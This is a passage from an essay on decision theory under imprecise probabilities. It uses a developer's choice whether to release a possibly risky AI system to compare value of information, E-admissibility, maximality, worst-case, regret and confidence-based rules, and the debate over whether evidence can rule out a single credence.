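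Learning whether *H* is actually true would be worth more. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard definition of the value of perfect information:

value = expected utility of choosing after learning the truth − expected utility of the best choice now

A developer who knew whether *H* was true would release if it were false and withhold if it were true, for an expected utility of 10(1 − *p*). At a credence of 3.9% this is 9.6, so the knowledge is worth 9.6 − 2.2 = 7.4 units. Howard proved that learning whether an event happens is always worth at least as much as learning the definitive number. Better elicitation only helps the developer act on their existing opinion, but facts about the system can correct that opinion if it is a bad one.

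Iskandar also recommends calculating the value of information for every probability function that the evidence allows, then comparing the results with the cost of getting the information. In the release decision, perfect information about *H* is worth 1.9 units at a credence of 1% and 9.0 at 10%. Its value is highest, at 9.5 units, when the credence is 5%, the break-even point at which releasing and not releasing have equal expected value. A study that would settle whether *H* is true and costs less than 1.9 units is therefore worth doing at any credence in the range.

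Real studies are less conclusive, but the developer could run the safety test described earlier, which gives the right result 80% of the time. Suppose it costs 1 unit. Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the higher one. Between the two, they should test and base the decision on the result.

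For the release decision, the same method gives these instructions:

- if *p* is below about 1.9%, release without testing
- if *p* is between about 1.9% and 15.2%, test, then release if the system passes and withhold if it fails
- if *p* is above about 15.2%, withhold without testing

The midpoint, the log-uniform mean and the geometric mean now all lead the developer to run the test. Even the lowest estimate, 1.8%, is only just outside the testing zone. The method for turning the range into a number seemed decisive when the developer had to release or withhold immediately, but it hardly matters when a fairly cheap test is available.

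### The same credence in every decision

Someone with one credence in *H* has to use it in every decision that depends on *H*, even if they can only estimate what it is, as Levi pointed out in discussing Ellsberg's urn.

Suppose the developer releases the system because *p* is "probably about 3%". The next day they consider hiring an emergency team, which would cost 2 units and reduce the loss from a disaster by 25. The team is worth hiring only if 25*p* is more than 2, so *p* must be above 8%. If the developer hires the team because "the risk could be 8% or 9%", without having learned anything new, at least one of the two decisions is a mistake. Caution doesn't justify making both decisions, because the utilities already account for how bad a disaster would be.

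A regulator might still use the top of the range, here 10%, when enforcing a safety threshold, as Jackson and colleagues suggest. But that figure would then include a safety margin, so it would be wrong to treat it as anyone's credence when choosing between other options.

Some of the formulas also give inconsistent probabilities. If *H* has a probability between 1% and 10%, its negation has a probability between 90% and 99%. The geometric means of these two ranges are 3.2% and 94.4%, which sum to only 97.6%. The developer can fix this by taking the geometric mean of the odds, 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, which gives 3.2% for *H* and 96.8% for its negation.

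The midpoint passes this check but can give the wrong credence after new evidence. If the developer starts with 5.5% and the system then fails the safety test, their new credence should be about 19%. If they instead update both ends of the range and then take the midpoint, they get about 17%. A person with one credence should therefore estimate it once and update that estimate, rather than apply the formula again to each new range.

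### Uncertainty about an objective rate

A range such as "1% to 10%" may also give the possible values of a real-world frequency. Suppose a type of component fails at a fixed rate, and an engineer thinks this rate is either 1% or 10%, with equal probability. Her credence that the next component will fail is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%. She has a single credence and knows it, so her credence is neither imprecise in Levi's sense nor indeterminate.

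The engineer gives a single failure the same probability as a colleague who is certain that the rate is 5.5%, but they disagree about two failures in two trials. The colleague multiplies 5.5% by itself and gets 0.3025%, while the engineer has to average the answers for the two possible rates, which gives 0.505%, as in the two-step attack above.

| Event | Credence if certain the rate is 5.5% | Credence if the rate is 1% or 10%, with equal probability |
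| --- | --- | --- |
| One failure in one trial | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Two failures in two trials | 0.3025% | 0.505% |
| At least one failure in ten trials | 43% | 37% |
| A failure in the next trial, after one failure | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| A failure in the next trial, after ten trials without one | 5.5% | 3.5% |

The engineer thinks two failures are more likely than her colleague does because one failure is evidence that the rate is 10%. For the same reason, she expects failures to cluster, so she also thinks ten trials with no failures are more likely. Howard showed that the probability of a given number of failures in *n* trials depends on the first *n* moments of the spread (the average rate, the average squared rate, and so on), so the mean is enough only for a single trial.

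Howard's example was nuclear power. If one plant in a group with a low failure probability does fail, the probability that a second plant will fail can rise significantly. Likewise, unless someone is completely certain that a coin is fair, seeing it land heads should make them expect heads a little more next time.

Drouin and colleagues give an example with two valves in parallel, where the system fails only if both valves fail to open. Engineers estimate the failure probability of both valves from the same data, so an estimate that is too low for one is too low for the other. The mean failure probability of each valve is 0.0015. Squaring it gives about 2.3 in a million for the system, but the mean of the squared probability is 6 in a million. They calculate that ignoring the shared uncertainty understates the mean risk by a factor of about 2.7. An analyst who discards every combination of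 failures whose estimated probability is below some cut-off might therefore wrongly discard this one.

They recommend that each run of a simulation draw one failure rate from the spread and use it for every component that shares the same data. If the simulation drew a new rate for each component, a high value for one would often coincide with a low value for another, and it would miss the cases where all of them are unreliable.

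In the release decision, uncertainty about a rate makes no difference if the developer has one system, one chance to decide and no way of learning more. Suppose the objective chance of *H* is either 1% or 10%, with equal probability. The developer's credence in *H* is 5.5%, so they should withhold, as should a developer who is certain that the chance is 5.5%. But if they can first watch ten comparable releases and none leads to a disaster, their credence falls to 3.5% and release becomes worth 3.0. After the same ten releases, the developer who was certain still has a credence of 5.5% and still withholds.

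None of this requires a new kind of probability. In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl accepts that people distinguish sure probability judgments from unsure ones. For example, most people will give a typical coin a 50% chance of landing heads but hesitate over a more unusual one. Pearl argues that ordinary probability models can already express this difference. The engineer's two possible rates are a simple case. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) go further and argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty.

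The source of a range affects what could narrow it. If the developer doesn't know their own credence, better questions could help them find it. If they are instead unsure of an objective rate, they need data, because another interview would only produce 5.5% again. A report that gives the range without the 5.5% leaves out the number the developer needs for a one-off decision, and readers who apply their own formula to the two ends may get 3.2% instead.

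The engineer's 5.5% depends on giving the two rates equal probability. If she gave the lower rate a probability of 80%, her credence in a failure would be 2.8%. Someone who thinks the evidence supports no particular split of probability between the two rates can't calculate a single credence, because different splits give every value from 1% to 10%.

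## Decision rules when no single credence is warranted

A developer who thinks the evidence favours no particular probability between 1% and 10% has an indeterminate credence in *H*, the claim that unrestricted release leads to a disaster. In the release decision, the expected utility of release (10 − 200*p*) then ranges from −10 to 8, and that of staged release (4 − 100*p*) from −6 to 3, while that of withholding stays at 0.

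Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, and each of the three options ranks first under at least one of them.

### E-admissibility

An option is E-admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one probability function in the credal set. Levi held that a rational person should choose only E-admissible options. Release qualifies because it is best at 3%, and withholding qualifies because it is best at 8%. Staged release isn't best at any value of *p*, so the developer may release or withhold but may not stage the release.

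Levi defended the requirement by comparing choice to belief. Just as nobody should judge a claim to be true after ruling it out as impossible, nobody should choose an option that is best under no permissible probability function. The developer may be unsure which probability to use, but staged release is not the best option under any of the candidates.

One objection is that this leaves the developer with two opposite options and no way to decide between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar objection from Jon Williamson, that incomparable options lead to paralysis. It replies that credal sets were used partly to represent options that can't be compared. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, a thesis that applies credal sets to climate policy, Seamus Bradley adds that when uncertainty is severe, rationality may only be able to rule some options out. He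 thinks that looking for the optimal choice on weak evidence isn't necessarily a good idea.

More strangely, E-admissibility can also forbid an option that it permits against each alternative alone. If the only alternative is release, the developer may choose staged release, which is better at credences above 6%. The developer may also choose it if the only alternative is withholding, since it is better than withholding below 4%. But when all three options are available, E-admissibility forbids staged release, because no single credence is both above 6% and below 4%.

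Levi accepted this. As with Ellsberg's bets, the developer who picks staged release from each pair hasn't judged it to be better, so the choice from the larger set of options doesn't contradict any earlier judgment.

### Maximality

Walley's rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option has a higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. Release is worse than staged release at probabilities above 6%, and withholding is worse than staged release at probabilities below 4%, so neither excludes staged release. Neither release nor withholding beats the other under every function, so the developer may choose any of the three.

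Every E-admissible option is also maximal. The two rules can disagree only when there are at least three options, as Troffaes (2018) points out in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*. Maximality avoids a strange feature of E-admissibility, which can rule out an option even if no other option beats it in a pairwise comparison.

The main argument against maximality is that it can permit an option that a coin toss beats. Suppose the developer tosses a fair coin, releases the system on heads and withholds it on tails. The expected utility is half that of release, or 5 − 100*p*, which is 1 unit more than staged release whatever *p* is. Troffaes uses a similar case to suggest that we shouldn't call an option like staged release optimal. The argument doesn't apply to E-admissible options, because if an option is best at some value of *p*, no lottery between the other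 options can beat it at that value.

How much this matters depends on whether the developer can decide by tossing a coin. If it can choose any lottery over the three options, staged release is no longer maximal and the two rules permit the same choices. Walley thought it reasonable to assume that people can randomise this way. Levi thought such cases were the exception, and pointed out that if every lottery were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options. A developer might also find it hard to justify to a regulator using a coin toss to decide whether to release a dangerous system.

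Levi had another objection, which doesn't depend on coins: an option can go from never being best to sometimes being best without any change in what maximality permits. Suppose we raise the utility of staged release by 2 units in both outcomes, to 6 − 100*p*. It is now the best option when *p* is between 4% and 6%, which seems like an important improvement, and it becomes E-admissible. Maximality still permits all three options, as it did before. Levi's own example altered his pair of $55 and $45 gambles so that each wins $45 or loses $55. Declining both, which was never best in the original version, is now best when the claim has a probability near 50%, but maximality permits it in both versions. Levi had allowed maximality in some special cases in 1980, but gave it up after criticism from Seidenfeld.

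A still more permissive rule, interval dominance, compares only the ranges of expected utility. It excludes any option whose highest expected utility is below another option's lowest. Here it excludes nothing. It wouldn't even exclude a version of release with a pointless fee of 1 unit, because that version's range, −11 to 7, overlaps with the range for ordinary release. The fee makes release worse at every value of *p*, but comparing the two ranges doesn't show that. Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first filter when there are many options, because it never excludes an option that maximality would keep.

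### Security and the worst case

Levi allowed a second test when more than one option is E-admissible. A common choice is security, which Levi took to mean an option's lowest expected utility across the credal set. That is −10 for release and 0 for withholding, so a developer who uses this test will withhold. Levi noted that security could also mean an option's worst possible outcome. The developer would still withhold, because the worst outcome of release is −190.

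He insisted that this wasn't pessimism, because the developer doesn't come to believe that the risk is 10%. The developer's beliefs narrow the choice to releasing or withholding but can't settle it, and security is another feature of the options that the developer may care about. Someone else could use a different second test, or none. Steele, in *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences*, finds a two-step rule of this kind very plausible, but argues that it departs further from expected utility theory than merely giving up a complete ranking of the options does.

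Under the worst-case rule, also called Gamma-maximin, the developer chooses the option whose lowest expected utility across the credal set is highest, whether or not that option is E-admissible. The lowest values are −10 for release, −6 for staged release and 0 for withholding, so the developer withholds.

Levi's two-step rule and the worst-case rule agree here, but they can disagree when the safest option is never best. Troffaes has an example with a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. These are three of its options:

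| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 4 | 1.20 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

The worst-case rule selects the sure payment. But at every probability of heads, at least one of the two bets has an expected utility of 2.4 or more, so the sure payment is never best. A person could also choose between the bets at random, with a 20% chance of taking the bet on tails and an 80% chance of taking the mixed bet. This has an expected utility of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands.

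The best-known defence of the worst-case rule is *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989). It starts from another of Ellsberg's problems, in which one urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls and another holds 100 black and red balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people have too little information about the other urn to form a single probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and, because they dislike uncertainty, value each bet at its lowest expected utility across that set.

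Gilboa and Schmeidler then proved that a person's preferences fit the worst-case rule, for some credal set and some utility function, exactly when the preferences meet five conditions. Three of these are common in decision theory, including the condition that the person can rank all the options. The other two are more distinctive:

- **Uncertainty aversion:** if a person is indifferent between two options, they like a lottery between the two at least as much as either one.
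- **Certainty-independence:** if a person prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same sure payoff doesn't reverse the preference.

The urn with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones shows why someone might accept uncertainty aversion. A $100 bet on black and a $100 bet on yellow each have a lowest possible expected value of zero. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets to take, the chance of winning is 1/3 however many balls are black, so the coin flip is a hedge with an expected value of $33.33.

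Certainty-independence is weaker than the usual condition in expected utility theory, which applies to mixing with any option, including one whose payoff is uncertain. This difference lets the worst-case rule account for Ellsberg's bets. The popular choices, I and IV, have the higher minimum expected value in their pairs, so the worst-case rule requires them, while E-admissibility only permits them. But the worst-case rule violates the sure-thing principle, because adding a $100 prize on yellow to both bets in the first pair reverses the preference.

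The theorem derives the set of probabilities from a person's preferences, so the set may not include every probability the evidence permits. A person who isn't much bothered by uncertainty might choose as if the range were 3% to 6% while considering anything from 1% to 10% permissible.

Another worry is that the worst-case rule uses so little of the credal set. Only the top of the range matters in the release decision, so the developer withholds whether the range is 1–10%, 9–10% or 0.001–10%. But if the top were 4.9%, the lowest expected utility of release would be 0.2 and the developer would release, while at 5.1% it would be −0.2 and the developer would withhold. If Lyon is right that the ends of a credal set are usually blurry, the decision can depend on the part of the set that the developer is least able to defend.

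The worst-case rule also responds oddly to better evidence. Troffaes points out that as a credal set shrinks, E-admissibility and maximality can rule out more options but never permit new ones. The worst-case rule usually selects one option even under complete ignorance, and may later select a different one. If the range narrows from 1–10% to 1–4%, E-admissibility goes from permitting both release and withholding to permitting only release, while the worst-case rule goes from requiring the developer to withhold to requiring release.

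For these three options, the worst-case rule amounts to adopting the top of the range as one's credence. But a bet that pays $1 if there is a disaster has its lowest expected value at the bottom of the range, where it is worth 1 cent. A developer who follows the rule will therefore choose as if the risk were 10% when deciding on release and 1% when pricing the bet.

### Minimax regret

Staged release does best under minimax regret, which Gilboa and Schmeidler trace to a 1954 book by the statistician Leonard Savage. At each value of *p*, an option's regret is the gap between its expected utility and that of the best option. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

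| Option | Regret at 1% | Regret at 5% | Regret at 10% | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Staged release | 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Withhold | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Staged release is never the best option, but it is never more than 6 units worse than the best. This might appeal to someone who expects to answer to critics at both ends of the range. E-admissibility forbids staged release, so a developer can't follow both E-admissibility and a rule that requires it.

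The choice under minimax regret depends heavily on which options are available. Staged release wins when all three options are available but loses to either of the others in a pair. If release is unavailable, the largest regrets are 6 for staged release and 3 for withholding, so the developer should withhold. Once release is available again, the developer should switch to staged release, even though release itself is not chosen. If withholding is unavailable, the largest regrets are 4 for release and 5 for staged release, so the developer should release.

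The result also depends on how we measure regret. The table compares expected utilities at each value of *p*, but we can instead compare actual outcomes. If *H* is false, the regrets are 0 for release, 6 for staged release and 10 for withholding. If *H* is true, they are 190, 96 and 0. Withholding now has the smallest maximum regret, and the calculation doesn't use the range from 1% to 10%.

Tossing a coin between release and withholding does better than staged release by this rule too, because the coin toss has a largest regret of 5 and staged release has one of 6. Savage himself lost confidence in minimax rules, and in the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics* he listed them among the "ill-founded" devices of frequentist statistics.

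### Weighting the worst and best cases

A developer who finds the worst-case rule too cautious can give some weight to the best case as well. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed this in 1951 for decisions without any probabilities, and the same idea works for a range of expected utilities. If *w* is the weight on the worst case, the scores are:

- release: 8(1 − *w*) − 10*w* = 8 − 18*w*
- staged release: 3(1 − *w*) − 6*w* = 3 − 9*w*
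- withhold: 0

Release scores highest when *w* is below 4/9, or about 44%, and withholding scores highest when *w* is above that. Staged release never scores highest, because release beats it when *w* is below 5/9 and withholding beats it when *w* is above 1/3. Setting *w* to 1 gives the worst-case rule, and setting it to 0 gives a best-case rule. The best-case rule always selects an E-admissible option, but few people would want to use it for a decision that might end in disaster.

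The weight measures the developer's attitude to uncertainty. The evidence doesn't determine it, so two developers with the same evidence and utilities could choose differently because one has a weight of 0.4 and the other 0.5. Stating the weight at least shows where they disagree. But a developer who had already decided to release could pick a weight that supports that decision.

The credence to which a given weight is equivalent depends on the decision. For the release decision, a weight of 0.4 on the worst case is equivalent to a credence of 4.6%, just below the break-even point. For the bet that pays $1 on a disaster, the best case is 10 cents and the worst case is 1 cent, so the same weight gives a value of 6.4 cents, equivalent to a credence of 6.4%. Like the worst-case rule, the weighted rule can select an option that is never best. For example, if every probability is permissible,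 a person whose weight is above 0.55 will decline both of Levi's original gambles.

### Keeping the status quo

*Knightian Decision Theory*, which the economist Truman Bewley first circulated in 1986, builds on Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they aren't. In Bewley's theory, a person prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected utility under every probability function in the credal set. This leaves many pairs of options unranked. Bewley therefore added an "inertia assumption" that people leave the status quo only for something they prefer to it.

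If the system is unreleased, the developer withholds it, because neither release nor staged release is better throughout the range. If the system is already on the market, the developer leaves it there, because withdrawing it isn't better throughout the range either. This assumes that the payoffs from here on are the same in both cases. If the developer has already begun a staged release, it continues that release.

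A rule that favours the status quo explains why someone with indeterminate credences needn't drift back and forth between options they can't rank. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a change, which may seem reasonable before a system is released. After release, the burden falls on whoever wants to withdraw the system, even if the evidence is the same. A regulator who followed the rule would block a system before its launch but do nothing about an identical one launched the day before. Developers would then have a reason to launch early. The rule also needs a definition of the status quo, which may be unclear if, for example, the system is due to replace an older one.

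Bewley's rule can use the same credal set as the worst-case rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if the chosen option's expected utility is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability function in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its minimum expected utility is at least as high. In these terms, neither release nor withholding is objectively rational over the other, but withholding is subjectively rational, so the case for it depends on caution as well as evidence.

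### Rules based on confidence

All the rules so far take the credal set as given, but the developer may be more confident in some ranges than in others. Suppose they are highly confident that the risk is between 1% and 10%, and moderately confident that it is between 2% and 4%. The decision theorist Brian Hill and the philosopher Richard Bradley have each developed rules that use these differences in confidence.

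These rules start with a series of nested credal sets. The smallest may contain a single best guess, and the person has more confidence in each larger set because it rules out less. The person then works out how much is at stake in the decision. Higher stakes require more confidence, and so a larger set. Finally, the person applies a rule such as the worst-case rule or Bewley's rule to that set.

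If moderate confidence is enough for the release decision, the relevant range is 2–4%:

| Option | Expected utility at 2% | Expected utility at 4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | 6 | 2 |
| Staged release | 2 | 0 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |

Release is the best option throughout this range. It is the only E-admissible option and the only maximal one, it has the highest worst case, and its regret is always zero. Even under Bewley's rule, the developer should now leave the status quo and release the system. But if the stakes call for high confidence, the range is 1–10% again, and a developer who uses the worst-case rule should withhold the system.

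The verdict therefore depends mostly on which of the two ranges is used. A disaster that is 19 times as bad as a successful release is good would probably count as high stakes. If the product were much smaller, with every utility divided by 100 and the same two ranges for its risk, the other rules would give the same verdict as before, because dividing every utility by 100 doesn't affect which option is best or has the highest worst case. A confidence-based rule could allow the developer to release the small product but require them to withhold the large one.

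This seems close to how people treat evidence in ordinary life, where they act on a best guess when a mistake would do little harm and want stronger evidence when it would do a lot. It also means the developer needn't apply the widest defensible range to every minor decision.

But small decisions can add up to a large one. Suppose the developer divides the full release into 100 parts, each with a hundredth of the benefit and a hundredth of the loss, and all depending on whether the same *H* is true. If the developer judges the parts one at a time, each might require only moderate confidence, so the developer would approve all 100, even though it would withhold the full release. To prevent this, the rule has to specify which decisions to group when assessing the stakes.

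The developer also has to say how confident they are in each range, and how much confidence each level of stakes requires. It isn't obvious how to elicit either. Someone who set the required confidence after seeing the results could choose the verdict.

### How these rules differ from using one credence

If the credal set contains only one function, all these rules reduce to ordinary expected utility maximisation, so with a single credence of 3% each supports release. Most also exclude an option if another has a higher expected utility under every function in the set, though interval dominance doesn't always do so.

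*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues including Levi, proves a further result for E-admissibility, maximality and the worst-case rule. If a person following one of these rules accepts several bets, and the rule made not betting unacceptable in each case, the bets can't together guarantee a loss. If they did, their total expected value would be negative under every function in the set, so under any given function at least one bet would have a negative expected value. Not betting would then have been an acceptable alternative to that bet. The rules can still allow people to pass up a sure gain.

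The differences from using a single credence show up when we vary the options:

| Rule | All three available | Release or staged | Staged or withhold | Release or withhold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One credence of 3% | Release | Release | Staged | Release |
| E-admissibility | Release or withhold | Either | Either | Either |
| Maximality | Any | Either | Either | Either |
| Worst-case rule | Withhold | Staged | Withhold | Withhold |
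| Minimax regret | Staged | Release | Withhold | Withhold |

A credence of 3% ranks release first, staged release second and withholding last, and every choice in that row follows this order. The choices under E-admissibility and minimax regret don't follow any single order. The worst-case rule produces one, but adding the same prize to two options can reverse their order, as Ellsberg's bets showed. Schervish and colleagues describe this as a trade between two parts of expected utility theory. The worst-case rule keeps a complete ranking but gives up independence, the condition behind the sure-thing principle, while E-admissibility gives up the ranking but keeps a form of independence.

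A developer who has a single credence but can't identify it doesn't need to make either sacrifice. If that credence is 3%, withholding because of the worst-case rule is a mistake that loses 4 units of expected utility by the developer's own standards.

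## Whether evidence can rule out a single credence

The developer needs the decision rules for indeterminate credences only if it is sometimes rational to have no single credence. Strict Bayesians deny that this is ever rational. The main argument against them starts from evidence that seems too thin or muddled to support an exact number.

### The argument from unspecific evidence

Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, gives an example that both sides use. A stranger on the street starts pulling things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should a passer-by be that the next object will be toothpaste? It could be 54%, 91% or 18%, and it is hard to think of a reason for preferring any of these. There are no statistics on what such people carry, and the situation has no obvious symmetry to exploit. (Elga thinks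 a rational person needs a single number even here, for reasons to do with betting.)

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A credence should be no more specific than the evidence for it.
2. Some evidence doesn't favour any one number over its neighbours.
3. So when the evidence is like this, a single number is unwarranted.

Several philosophers have argued that credences should match the evidence in precision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Scott Sturgeon's version, on which sharp evidence warrants a sharp attitude and fuzzy evidence warrants at best a fuzzy one. Mark Kaplan wrote that people who assign an exact probability to every hypothesis are "not giving evidence its due". Like Levi, he objected to such precision even as an ideal, no matter how closely people could approach it.

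James Joyce supports the same demand with John Maynard Keynes's distinction between the balance of evidence and its weight. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses. Another comes from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias, and nobody has tossed it. The evidence about each coin is evenly balanced between heads and tails, but there is much more of it for the first. A strict Bayesian will probably have a credence of 50% in heads for both. A credal set can give 50% for the first coin and every value from 0 to 100% for the second.

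The width of a range of credences isn't a reliable measure of how much evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence.

Joyce also used the factory coin to show how much a single probability function commits a person to. Suppose someone spreads their credence evenly over all the possible biases. Every number of heads from 0 to 100 is then equally likely in 100 tosses, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101. That is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. This person must therefore think it a very small mistake to bet $100 on the die rather than on fewer than 17 heads. Joyce doubted that anyone's evidence about the coin could justify that judgment.

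Likewise, if the developer has a credence of 4.9% in a disaster, it must consider the disaster less likely than drawing the only black ball from an urn of 20 balls, and more likely than drawing the only black ball from an urn of 21.

Strict Bayesians can reply that a rational person suspends judgment by spreading credence evenly. This works fairly well for the coin, which has two sides and no known bias. For the bag, the even spread depends on how the passer-by sorts the possibilities. "Toothpaste or something else" gives toothpaste 50%, while "toothpaste, a jellyfish or something else" gives it 33%. The philosopher Jon Williamson answers that the choice of categories expresses some of our evidence. That may be right when people have reasons for their categories, but the passer-by doesn't seem to have any.

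There is also disagreement about how often evidence is too unspecific to justify a single credence. On one view, this happens whenever the evidence doesn't settle the objective chances, which would include nearly everything people are uncertain about. On a narrower view, the clearest cases are conflicts between strong considerations, such as a trial where both sides have a compelling case, or a dispute between experts who have all seen the same data. Evidence about a catastrophic AI risk would be this unspecific on the first view, and also on the second if well-informed experts disagree strongly about the risk.

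### Indifference and indecision

Someone who has no single credence will have no preference between some pairs of options. Strict Bayesians can describe a lack of preference only as a tie. Kaplan thought this left out people who are undecided, who, unlike people who are indifferent, have not determined that the two options are equally good.

As in the release decision, a small improvement can distinguish the two. Suppose a person drawing from Ellsberg's urn can choose between a bet that pays $90 on black and a sure $30. If their credence in black is exactly 1/3, the bet is also worth $30 to them, so they are indifferent, and adding a penny to the sure payment would make them take it. If they instead regard every split of the sixty balls as permissible, the bet is worth anything from nothing to $60, and they could still reasonably choose it over a sure $30.01, or even $40.

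A series of choices can distinguish indifference from indecision, even when a single choice does not. An indifferent person always takes the option with an extra penny, while an undecided person may not. This insensitivity to small improvements answers the old behaviourist objection that the distinction is empty because everyone has to choose something in the end.

Beliefs can show the same pattern without any bets. A detective might read hundreds of pages of evidence and still be unable to say which of two suspects is more likely to be guilty. She then learns that one of them lived slightly closer to the scene. If she had judged the two exactly equally likely, this should tip her towards that suspect. But many people would think it reasonable for her to remain undecided.

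A strict Bayesian can say that the detective has a single credence but can't find it, which is quite plausible with hundreds of pages to weigh. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield takes a position in between. She holds that the evidence always supports an exact credence, but that people with limited time and brainpower aren't always required to have one. On this view, the detective may have no single credence, though a being who could process the whole file would. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that complexity explains only some of the cases. It doesn't explain the case of the passer-by, whose evidence is three objects from a bag and who would gain nothing from another week of thought.

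### Uncertainty about which credence to have

In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) gives the most thorough reply to the argument. She accepts that unclear evidence should affect our attitudes, but thinks a person with a single credence can already express that effect by being uncertain which credence is rational.

For example, the developer could have a credence of 3% in a disaster and a credence of only 20% that the evidence supports a figure anywhere near 3%. These are ordinary credences in two different claims. The developer's doubt is the low credence in the second claim, so it doesn't require a new kind of credence.

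A person who gives a range may be uncertain about an objective rate, like the engineer with her two possible failure rates, or about what their own credence is. Carr adds uncertainty about what the evidence supports, and argues that even an ideal reasoner could have it. Someone may have good evidence that they tend to be overconfident on a topic and equally good evidence that they tend to be underconfident. They may then have no reason to move their credence in either direction, but they still have good reason to doubt that it is right.

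Carr uses this to answer Joyce's question about the die. A person who isn't sure that the evidence justifies 17/101 will also be unsure whether betting on the die would be a mistake, even though their credences favour the coin. A 50% credence in heads also isn't the same as believing that the coin is fair, because someone who began by spreading their credence evenly over the coin's possible biases should move to 80% after three heads in a row.

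The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that strict Bayesians can draw such distinctions, but points out that these can't justify a preference for betting on the fair coin now. The person currently gives both coins a 50% chance of heads, so bets on them have the same expected value. This counts against Carr only if the preference is rational, which strict Bayesians deny.

In another version of the argument, Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson compare having an exact credence to reading too much into a clock. If your only source for the time is a digital clock that shows 4:03, you aren't justified in believing that it is 4:03 and 36 seconds. Carr would reply that this is a belief about the time, whereas the number in a credence describes the person who has it. People can have an exact blood pressure, and perhaps an exact degree of hunger, without claiming to know anything exact about the world.

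That seems a good answer to the charge that a credence of 50% claims too much about the coin, but it is less convincing as an answer to the charge of arbitrariness. We expect people to have reasons for their credences, though not for their blood pressure, and the passer-by has no reason for choosing 54% over 55%.

Carr doesn't try to supply one. She argues that if rationality requires us to withhold judgment about which credence is rational, a theory that named the rational credence would undermine itself. She mentions one principle that would at least link the two levels, on which a person's credence should be an average of the credences that might be rational, weighted by how likely each is to be the rational one. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the evidence supports 2%, a 25% chance that it supports 5%, and a 25% chance that it supports 8%. The average is 4.25%,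 so the developer should release the system. But someone who can't justify 4.25% directly may find it just as hard to justify those weights, and slightly different weights would favour withholding the system. Carr acknowledges that a person may also be uncertain about the weights.

She also questions whether unclear evidence would require an indeterminate credence, even if there were no fact about which number it supports. Suppose I promise you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to your lecture, and you arrive in trousers that are a borderline case of neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but it doesn't follow that I ought to pay in some indeterminate way, such as by hiding £100 somewhere near you. Similarly, it could be indeterminate which single credence the evidence requires, but determinate that it requires a single one.

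The example shows that the conclusion doesn't follow automatically from unclear evidence, but not that the developer must have a single credence. Carr defends only the view that a single credence is always *permissible*, against those who say that evidence sometimes forbids it. Strict Bayesians go further and say that a single credence is always *required*. Even if all of Carr's arguments succeed, a developer could still rationally have an indeterminate credence, and a range in a safety report could express it.

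### Are the ends of a range arbitrary too?

Carr's other main objection is that the charge of arbitrariness also applies to ranges, because of the worry Lyon raised about exact endpoints. If the evidence about the bag is too unclear to pick out one number, it seems too unclear to pick out the two ends of a range. Walley largely conceded the point, writing that a credal set meant to capture someone's beliefs completely needs "the same kind of precise discriminations as the Bayesian theory".

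If a defender of imprecise credences can say that several ranges are permissible and none needs defending against the others, a strict Bayesian can say the same about single numbers. Someone who allows a free choice between 20–80% and 20–81% has no obvious reason to forbid one between 54% and 55%.

Another is to use the full range from 0 to 100% whenever the chances are unknown. This avoids choosing endpoints, but hardly anyone knows the exact chance of anything, so nearly every credence would be the same. Learning from experience would also be impossible. Suppose the developer starts with the full range and the system passes the safety test described earlier. A member of the credal set that assigned a risk of 99.75% before the test assigns 99% after it. Because other members started even closer to 100%, the range after the test is still 0 to 100%.

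The remaining option is to blur the endpoints, as Lyon proposes, by giving each probability function a degree of membership in the set. Carr argues that this brings back the single credence. The degrees would most naturally measure how compatible each function is with the evidence. But a rational person already has credences about that, and can use them to calculate a weighted average of the functions. The blurred set then looks like a complicated way of describing someone who has one credence and is unsure whether it is the right one.

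Lyon warns that a degree of membership isn't the probability that a function is the person's *true* credence. This warning doesn't block the argument, because Carr is talking about the probability that a function is *rational*. A better response may be that more than one credence can be fully compatible with the evidence. If 3% and 4% both are, each gets the highest possible degree, and the degrees won't add up to 100% as the probabilities of rival hypotheses would. We can rescale them to add up to 100%, but then we need a reason to think that the rescaled numbers should guide anyone's choices.

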